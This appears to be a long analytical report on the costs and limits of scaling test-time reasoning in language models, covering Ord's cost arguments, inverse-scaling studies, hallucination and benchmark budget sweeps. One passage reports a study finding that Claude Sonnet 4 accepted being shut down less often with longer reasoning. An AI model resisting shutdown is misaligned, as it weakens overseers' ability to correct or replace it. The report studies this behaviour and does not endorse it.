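Estimates for the original disproof need the same correction. OpenAI published a 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. Rybin guesses that the full version was 20 times as long, or one or two million tokens, which at $50 per million would cost no more than $100. Understanding AI notes that, according to OpenAI's chart, the model solves the problem only about half the time even at the largest budget, so the expected cost of a proof is about twice that of a successful run. Neither figure includes the attempts on other Erdős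 problems. Even so, a few hundred dollars would be a remarkably low price for a result like this, and that is the best support Brown has for his argument about value.

The problem also suited a language model. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because this kind of work "consumes much time and frequently doesn't work out". A model can try many unpromising routes at little cost, and a finished proof can be checked. Fewer problems in medicine or business allow both.

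### What Brown concedes, and what changed

In 2024 Brown described the limit on test-time compute in dollars. By the Latent Space interview in June 2025 there was a second limit, the time a model takes to think. Models then thought for about 15 minutes at most, and Brown expected this to grow to hours, days and weeks. But if a model takes three weeks to answer, testing it takes at least three weeks, and researchers often need one result before they can design the next experiment. In drug discovery the delay could be much longer, because finding out whether a drug extends life takes years however fast the model is. Brown called this the strongest case for expecting AI progress to take a long time. In June 2026 Brown used the same point to argue against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves almost overnight.

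Running many agents at once saves time, but Brown told Patel that it is a "less efficient" use of compute because no single agent has all the context. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on the Stanford lecture, Liu adds that separate attempts may repeat the same mistake. Brown's slides include an example from Minerva, a Google language model. Taking the most common of many answers raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples.

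Two independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, have a 19% chance of at least one success. A single chain of thought twice as long uses the same number of tokens, so it is the better choice if it succeeds more than 19% of the time. Rybin compared OpenAI's curve for the unit distance problem with this kind of repeated sampling and found that longer reasoning scaled better.

In 2024 Brown warned developers against investing heavily in custom scaffolds, because better models would make them unnecessary. By 2026 Brown's own examples used scaffolds to run for days and weeks. The two positions are fairly consistent, since the scaffold Brown imagines for GPT-5.5 is a general one that lists strategies and tries them. The unit distance case also supports the earlier warning, because the newer model did without a scaffold what GPT-5.5 needed help to do.

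OpenAI itself follows this argument only partway. Brown says the company encourages its mathematicians and physicists not to spend all their time pushing current models to the limit on open problems, because it would rather build better models. He estimates that each release cuts the cost of a result like the unit distance disproof by a factor of ten to a hundred, and releases come every few months. A buyer who expects this has good reason to wait, unless having the answer now is worth paying ten times as much.

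## Toby Ord's case that logarithmic returns mean exponential costs

Ord is concerned about who has to keep paying for longer thinking as its price rises. He made the argument in a series of essays in 2025 and has since softened parts of it.

### What the logarithmic axis hides

Charts of technical progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis. On a plot of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, explosive growth becomes a straight line and looks tamer than it is. The o1 chart has its logarithmic axis at the bottom, which has the opposite effect. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calls the trend "a disappointing logarithmic increase in capabilities". Solving the formula for the line for compute instead of score gives

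C = 10^((S − a)/b)

which is an exponential.

Computer scientists often take exponential cost as a sign that a problem, or the current approach to it, is intractable. It is also typical of brute force, where a program tries the same simple thing repeatedly. Repeated sampling gives much the same straight line as o1, so the chart can't show whether o1 does anything better than guess many times. Ord guessed that it does. Rybin's later comparison on the unit distance problem suggests Ord was right, since longer reasoning scaled better than repeated sampling.

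Ord estimates that the high-compute version of o3 cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle, when an untrained person would solve one for $3. Assuming that costs fall by a factor of four each year, he estimated that o3 would take about five years to match the human price, and concluded that it gave a glimpse of 2030 rather than three months of progress. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that prices have fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023, which would close the gap in under three years.

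### A bill for every answer

Ord's second essay for the same research group, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), adds up the compute a model uses over its whole life:

C ≈ N·D + C_post + d·N·I

N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The model gives d answers, each I tokens long. C_post is the compute for later training stages, including reinforcement learning. For a model of GPT-4's size, Ord takes N as 10^12, D as 10^13 and I as 1,000. Answering then uses more compute than pre-training once the model has given more than ten billion answers, and Ord reports that leading commercial models usually do.

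Suppose such a model gives 100 billion answers, and ignore C_post. Pre-training takes 10^25 units of compute and the answers take 10^26 in total. Making every answer ten times longer multiplies total compute by about nine. Using ten times as much compute for pre-training multiplies the total by less than four, because developers usually split the increase between a bigger model and more text, and only the bigger model raises the compute per answer. Ord says the extra compute for longer answers "can't be made up in volume".

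The same formula supports Brown's case when the model has very few questions to answer. A developer with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the answer cost as much as pre-training. The objection is therefore strongest against giving everyone long thinking by default, and much weaker against spending heavily on a few hard problems.

### How much of the gain comes from length

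The cost per answer would matter less if reinforcement learning mainly made models better at a fixed answer length. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate that kind of gain from the gain due to longer answers. Ord compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, assuming 3.7 was built from it. Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far below the line the older model fell at its own length. That gap is the gain from training without extra tokens.

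| Test | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest papers) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had estimated a split closer to half and half. They credited training with all of Sonnet 3.7's gain with thinking switched off, but in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. The 92% is probably too high, because a straight line fits poorly so close to a score of zero. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain. These estimates all come from two models from one company, both now old.

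### One hundred times against ten thousand

A company pays for training only once, so it could still try to make up for the smaller effect by doing much more of it. Ord argues from the o1 chart that this soon becomes unaffordable. In the training panel, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised it from 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 16 points for training and 30 for test-time compute, which Ord rounds to half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training takes four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100. Ten times more reinforcement learning is then worth about as much as three times more thinking.

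Ord checked this against later models. A chart from o3's launch shows accuracy on a version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, three for o1 and one more for o3. The exact multiple depends on the fit. The o1 readings give about 4,300 with a straight line and 11,000 with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and the o3 readings give about 7,400 and 4,500. So 10,000 is a fair round number for these charts, perhaps a little high.

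The other checks use token counts. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The GPT-5 check is weak because Ord doesn't know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had and infers a tenfold increase from the result.

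Reinforcement learning looked like a bargain at first because it started from almost nothing. If the total training bill for o1 was 1.01 times the cost of pre-training, ten times more reinforcement learning raised it only to 1.1 times. For a company with many users, that is far cheaper than tripling the length of every answer. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In October Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind and expected one more cheap jump, though a later version of his essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows "another jump or two".

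Ord also applies the rule to a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pre-training compute. He takes that to be worth 1,000 times more test-time compute, and therefore a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres the size of the one it trained in. This estimate is shakier than the rest, because the exchange rate Jones found in Hex was fifteen times more search for ten times more training. At that rate, the step would take about 225 times more test-time compute and about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning, which no company could afford either.

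### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts much of Ord's argument in a February 2026 response for Epoch AI. Denain agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often uses compute more efficiently than further reinforcement learning. Denain also agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But Denain expects falling prices to make the extra cost temporary.

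Denain doubts the figure of 10,000. One complaint was that the chart's axes had no numbers, but OpenAI later published a version with relative compute marked. Ord reproduces that version, which confirms the hundredfold span.

Denain's caution about estimating slopes from a few data points still applies, and slopes also vary widely between training methods. Denain cites a study, at much lower compute than o1 or o3, in which one reinforcement learning recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common algorithm, on comparable tests. The slope is in the exponent, so a difference like that greatly changes the compute needed. Gaining 60 points takes 10,000 times the compute at 15 points per tenfold increase, 1,000 times at 20 and only 100 times at 30. Doubling the training slope would therefore eliminate the whole difference between training and thinking.

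OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the bill, and Denain thinks the methods have probably improved a lot since o3, largely through better and more varied training tasks. Ord counters that the other leading companies' models were roughly level with OpenAI's in 2025, so no company's training curve seemed to have a much better slope. Neither can settle this for newer models, because the companies keep their training curves confidential.

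Denain also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of thinking would have made possible before, including many of the long software tasks used by the evaluation group METR. The AIME comparison can't show this, because models can improve on that test through either reinforcement learning or more thinking.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Ord also examines METR's tests in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which here means the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and Ord asks whether the cost per hour of work has been growing too. He defines this as the cost of a task at the model's horizon divided by the horizon's length.

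Ord couldn't answer this from METR's total spending, because METR deliberately keeps running a model well past the point where its results stop improving. He used a METR chart from the launch of GPT-5 that plots time horizon against spending on logarithmic axes. On such a chart, every fixed price per hour is a straight line with a slope of one. Ord moved such a line left until it just touched a model's curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot, because the model's cost per hour is lowest there. He placed the start of the plateau where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

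At the sweet spot, Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 about $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks cost about 25 times as much but were less than three times as long, and the model still fails half the time.

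Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and compared METR's record results to Formula 1, "showing what is possible, but not what is practical". Among the essay's caveats are that it covers few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer ones from o1, an expensive model. By February 2026, Ord was calling the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online question-and-answer session.

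Even that may concede too much. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* distinguishes costs that rise because tasks are bigger, as they do for human workers, from costs that rise as a share of what a human would charge. A later analysis on Redwood's blog calculated those shares from METR's records of individual runs. Successful runs near each model's horizon cost roughly 3% of the human price, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Horizons also doubled about every three months even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human price.

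The two results differ mainly because Ord's chart plots the spending cap on every task, and GPT-5 gets its horizon partly from succeeding at some tasks much longer than that horizon. The cap has to cover those long tasks, so dividing it by the shorter horizon overstates the cost of an hour. GPT-5's typical successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10. Successful runs are probably cheaper than failed ones, which makes the models look cheaper than they are, but including failures changed little except for OpenAI's early reasoning models. The run-by-run data are better evidence than the chart, and they leave little support for rising hourly costs. Each model's curve still flattens at the end, where GPT-5 needs much bigger budgets for slightly longer horizons.

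### Slower progress and unequal access

Extra compute has driven much of AI progress since 2020, and Ord expects that boost to become perhaps half as important. This forecast is less certain than the arithmetic behind it. Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount from 2027, and accepts that some new way of using compute could restore the old pace. METR's time horizons might keep rising anyway, because they don't account for the exploding cost of reaching them.

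Long thinking also changes who gets the best answers. Until o1, anyone could get the same assistant for about a dollar a day. Ord compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everyone else. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version that used the most test-time compute.

Using more compute per task also limits how widely a developer can deploy a new model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times more compute per task, the developer can use the model for only 1% as many tasks when it is first ready. The first systems to match people at a given job might also cost more than the people do. Ord sees this as an advantage because researchers could study such systems and show them to governments before companies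 used them widely.

### Rules that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that a California law also uses a compute threshold. All three rules rely on training compute as a fair guide to what a model can do.

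Ord's Forethought essay suggests that each tenfold increase in test-time compute is worth roughly a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold, would then perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it had 10,000 times more compute per answer. Many models stop improving long before that, as Ord says, but companies have been raising the limit. A regulator could also count test-time compute, but regulating how people use a model is harder than regulating the model itself.

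If running a model is the main expense, its weights (the file of learned parameters) are also worth less to a thief, who would still have to pay for every answer. Freely downloadable models become less useful and less dangerous for the same reason. Smaller companies might find it easier to compete, because the software industry's usual advantage of high upfront costs and almost no cost per customer would shrink.

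Ord allows that much of this would no longer hold if a company could let a model think at length during training, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process with each new model. AlphaGo Zero's network learned Go this way. If the method worked for language models, part of the cost of thinking would become a one-off cost again. Ord is unsure that it would work, since the process might stall early or need ever larger models. The method would also create a different problem for regulators, because the European rules require oversight only once a company deploys a model. A company could therefore improve its best systems a long way before anyone outside knew.

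## The case that longer thinking often stops helping or does harm

Ord objects to the price of each further gain, but on some tasks longer thinking brings no gain, and on a few it lowers the score. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such declines in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Inverse scaling means performance gets worse as some resource grows, in this case the number of reasoning tokens. Several of them worked at Anthropic, which sells reasoning models, so they had no commercial motive to find fault with such models.

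They tested nine models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and three models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a reasoning budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt or, for OpenAI's models, used the low, medium and high settings. In the natural version, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy at each rank.

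Experimenters set the length only in the controlled version. In the natural version, a model may write more because it is already confused, so the confusion could explain both the length and the mistake.

### Counting an apple and an orange

The simplest task begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are, so the answer is always two. Between those two sentences, the team inserted one to five distractors. Some were statements full of numbers, such as probabilities, and others were pieces of Python code that suggested a different way of counting. The team used 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

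With little or no reasoning, the models simply counted two fruits. In longer chains of thought, a model typically started with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, returned to the distractors, and gave a wrong number. Gema and colleagues noticed that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This works well on most exam questions, where the numbers are relevant.

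With the numerical distractors, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer, in both the natural and controlled versions of the experiment. With the code distractors, it fell to about 80% in the controlled version. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five numerical distractors, but only in the natural version. Opus 4's smaller fall is better evidence that length itself does harm, because it also appeared in the controlled version.

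OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the distractors, and with the code it did better when it reasoned for longer. It was weaker on problems that looked familiar, which the team tested with 812 easy questions resembling famous paradoxes. One mentions a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, and the answer is one. The models whose reasoning the team could read noted that this looked like the birthday paradox and started solving that instead. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, probably because they disguised the resemblance.

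### Grades, logic puzzles and being switched off

In another task, which used real data, the models predicted the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of sleep, study time and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with the true grade. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study time. As its reasoning budget grew, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little, and its errors grew. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, the problem nearly disappeared, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for eight of the nine models.

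The third task was 200 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives where, or does which job. The largest puzzles have 64 cells to fill in, so at about 100 tokens per deduction, a model that never backtracks needs about 6,400 tokens, well within the limit. In the natural version, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse in their longer answers. The models worked through the clues in order in the shortest answers, but in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept doubting sound deductions. Results in the controlled version were mixed. Opus 4 improved, got worse, and then recovered at the longest budgets.

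Longer reasoning also changed how some models responded to the prospect of being shut down. When asked how it felt about a plan to unplug it in favour of a better assistant, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most. In its longer answers, it often questioned whether the preference it expressed was real. o3's acceptance rate rose slightly with more reasoning, from 72% to 76%, and most of the team's other safety tests showed no clear trend.

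Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make accuracy fall, so the results don't show how common such falls are. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one that adds irrelevant information, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, gives a better idea of how often longer reasoning fails to help. According to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs, a higher reasoning budget failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy fell in several of those 21.

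### Facts the model never learned

Brown gives the capital of Bhutan as an example of a question that thinking can't answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested how far this holds by giving 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, without search or other tools, and increasing the amount of reasoning. They counted right answers, wrong answers (which they call hallucinations) and refusals separately.

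Longer thinking hardly changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three tests. GPT-5 gained three to five points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a test whose questions require combining several facts, and nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget cut them off before they had finished. Some thinking can still be better than none, but accuracy soon stops improving.

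Longer reasoning often came with more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, when reasoning grew at least eightfold, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Two models made fewer errors with more reasoning, but mostly because they declined to answer more often. This accounted for 93% of the reduction in Grok-3 mini's errors.

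In one example, more reasoning turned a refusal by gpt-oss-20b into a wrong answer. Asked when a researcher had received an honour from an association for artificial intelligence, the model considered a few possibilities at low effort and declined to answer. At high effort it wrote "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and an online list of fellows that it could not consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Wrong answers also appeared earlier at high effort, on average 17% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 46% at low effort. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

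They also give a theoretical reason why accuracy has a ceiling. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't derive them from anything else. Reasoning can't add information about the answer that training didn't leave in the model. If training left no trace of the birthday, the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, however many tokens it writes. A model that guesses on 365 such questions will get about one right and 364 wrong, so becoming more willing to answer barely raises its accuracy but adds many errors. The argument doesn't apply once the model can look the fact up.

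### Misreading a picture

Image questions have a similar limit, because reasoning in words can't correct a detail the model got wrong at the start unless it looks at the image again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and four versions of each question.

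Visual perception mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less on those questions than on text and symbols. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Questions with images make up 58% of the exam, so perception caused a disproportionate share of the errors. The exam also concentrates on known weaknesses, since the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

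Inspecting an image repeatedly also has limited value. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and gives them tools to inspect each image and run code. At their highest settings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length.

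In image and video search, reasoning may be almost unnecessary. These search systems use an embedder, a model that turns images, video or text into lists of numbers so that similar items get similar lists. Some newer embedders write a chain of thought first. Lee (2026), in *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval*, ran five of them with and without it. The reasoning brought small gains, mostly on video, which were statistically significant for only three of the five models, and for only two after a simple correction to the lists of numbers. Giving the models a short text in place of their own reasoning worked better and took much less computation.

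### When the lowest setting is enough

People who build products with these models often find the same thing. Izzy Miller, who leads AI research at the data company Hex, says in OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) that when Hex tried the model in its software, "low reasoning effort gave us our best results", because the model recognised when data was missing and didn't follow bad leads. Miller gives no figures, and OpenAI picked the comment for a guide that promotes the model's low cost. However, OpenAI profits from longer thinking, so it has little reason to exaggerate this point.

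FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, first published in February 2026, has figures for similar work. The company gave four leading models more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or checking a claim.

| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low | Cost per task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 |
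| Claude 4.6 Opus | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 |

Two points on 150 tasks is about three tasks, so the drops for Gemini and GPT-5 and the gain for Claude 4.6 Opus could all be due to chance. The increase in cost is clear, at 47% to 180% per task. FutureSearch's explanation is that web research depends on finding the right information, and that at high effort a model second-guesses good early findings and pursues marginal sources. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, in *Rerank Before You Reason*, reached a compatible result with agents that search a collection of documents. Reordering the search results to put the most relevant first often improved accuracy more than additional reasoning did.

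Easy tasks leave even less room for improvement. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) gave one model a program with eight planted bugs and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems, running each three times at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks, and high effort took about 50% longer on the program and a third longer on the problems. This test was very small, but larger tests show similar results. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Opus 5.5's thinking tokens by about 84% on the legal test LegalBench, mainly by choosing low effort, and accuracy changed by less than a point.

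### Why a longer answer can be a worse one

A missing fact or a misread picture explains why extra reasoning doesn't help, but not why it lowers accuracy. One possible cause is that errors accumulate. Suppose each step of reasoning has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never catches. The chance that the reasoning is still sound is then 82% after 20 steps (0.99^20) and 37% after 100. Real models catch some of their mistakes, and on a hard problem the extra steps also bring the solution closer. Accuracy should therefore rise while the solution is still incomplete and fall once further steps mostly add risk. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Wu and others that found this upside-down U pattern.

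The model solves the apple-and-orange question almost at once, so every further step is a chance to go wrong. The distractors make this worse because each time the model returns to them, it writes more text about them, which it then reads when choosing its next words.

Training may also teach models to think for too long. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, and on hard problems those come more often after long reasoning. Unless the developer also penalises length, little in the training teaches a model when to stop. Gema and colleagues suspect that training also rewards recognising familiar problems and applying known methods, which would explain the birthday question, but they didn't test this. Kalai and others similarly argue that training and benchmarks reward guessing more than admitting ignorance, which fits the rise in wrong answers on SimpleQA.

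Some evidence suggests that developers can correct the habit. The news site The Decoder describes experiments with problems made by joining two smaller ones. For every model tested, the amount of reasoning differed substantially from what the two parts needed separately. The researchers then trained models on solutions whose length matched the sum of the parts, and these models got more answers right on the first try than models with ordinary training.

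### Do the falls persist in the models of 2026?

A defender of longer thinking can reply that most of this evidence is old or comes from small token budgets. Companies have replaced every model that Gema and colleagues tested, and a typical model generating 50 tokens a second would use up the longest budget in their study in less than six minutes. Opus 4's recovery on the logic puzzles also suggests that some declines might reverse with more time.

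Tests of newer models give this reply considerable support. A 2026 Reddit post claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got worse at programming above the "high" setting. Part of the evidence was its score on the FrontierCode benchmark, which was 44.4% at the second-highest setting and 43.3% at the highest. The software company Latitude considered a 1.1-point gap on a single run to be noise, but it expected its own test to find a real drop and published that prediction before running it.

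Latitude tested a model on a bug that made a function sometimes run twice when it should run once. The model had to fix it without running any tests. From the lowest of five effort settings to the highest, it succeeded in 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 of 13 tries. When it could run tests, it solved all of a separate set of six tasks at every setting. In most of the failed runs, the model understood the bug but rewrote a part of the program that it should have left alone. The result comes from a single bug, which Latitude chose because it was the only one in its collection on which models had ever performed differently.

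The same experiment shows the problem with ranking answers by length. Raising the setting took the model from no successes to eight. But among the 13 runs at the highest setting, the failed runs used a median of 10,535 tokens and the successful ones 8,282, and the longest run failed. Anyone who looked only at those runs might conclude that longer thinking was harmful. With so few runs, the difference in length could be chance.

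Martin reports that on the 50 most difficult FrontierCode tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort, for about 3.5 times the cost. But Martin also warns that high effort can cause overthinking and "can degrade answer quality", because deliberation helps only while there is still evidence to find.

For the models of 2026, the evidence that extra thinking is wasted is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The weak returns on images come from models tested in November, and Lee's results on image and video search date from December. The drops that FutureSearch measured are small enough to be noise, and three of its four models date from 2025. None of these tests repeats the apple-and-orange questions, so they don't show whether newer models still lose ten or twenty points on questions they can answer without thinking.

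## Where performance stops rising with a larger budget

Even on a task where thinking helps, more tokens may stop improving performance beyond some budget. Brown argues that nobody finds this budget for a recent model before the next one is released. The most thorough search so far comes from AISI, whose tests Brown cites. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than usual and recorded where each score stopped rising.

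### A sweep of up to 100 million tokens

The team ran the same five benchmarks on three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and both companies have since replaced them.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Carries out jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
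| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes problems in real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Responds to difficult medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |

Each model attempted each task ten times, for about 24,000 runs in all. In five of the ten runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

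Every test used the same simple scaffold. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary, a step called compaction. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try something quite different, up to 999 times. A run ended when it reached the token cap, or when a second model judged that the last three or more answers were the same. Runs with feedback also ended at the first correct answer.

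The caps count both input and output tokens, and an agent normally processes its whole history again at every turn. If that history stays near 130,000 tokens, a budget of 10 million tokens runs out after about 77 turns. The team also limited each turn to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the length at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. A bigger budget therefore allowed more turns and more attempts, but the limit on reasoning in each turn stayed at about the longest budgets that Gema and colleagues tried.

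McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved once the model gave a right answer, even if it later changed that answer. A curve built this way can flatten but never fall, so the study cannot detect the kind of harm Gema's team looked for. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change.

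### Where each curve flattened

To decide whether a curve was still rising, the team looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points at a given budget, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in budget. They called growth weak when g was below one point. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling added at least 0.3 points.

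They also measured how much each score rose between the budget published tests usually allow and the cap. The fourth column here divides each gain by the number of tenfold budget increases it took, which makes the gains easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and cap, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 | most of the newer ones |
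| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 | all six |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 | one of six without feedback |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 | mixed |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 | none |

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. Every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times larger added a third of a point. Missing medical knowledge could explain this, since thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. The test may also be too insensitive to show gains from extra thinking. On the other benchmarks, newer models generally beat older ones at the cap, but on HealthBench the release date made almost no difference, even though the models came out over a span of ten months.

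McFadyen and colleagues report that going beyond the usual budget on TerminalBench adds little, but also that no model had reached a plateau. Both are true because the larger budget, 10 million tokens, is only 37% above 7.3 million, the top of the range for the usual budget. A gain of 1.3 points over such a small increase is a fairly steep slope, though far below the 30 points per tenfold increase on the o1 chart. The usual budget is uncertain because TerminalBench limits time, not tokens. It allows between ten minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task, which the team converted to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks combined.

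Results on Humanity's Last Exam fall in between. All six models were still improving at 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, five of them stopped improving between there and 5 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 was still improving at the 5 million cap. Telling the models whether they were right nearly doubled the average gain, and with that feedback Opus 4 was also still improving at the cap.

FrontierMath is the best evidence that the budget at which performance levels off differs between models. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept gaining up to larger budgets. But the team had only twelve problems, all of them public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. The gain also varied widely between models, averaging 11.7 points with a spread of 11.

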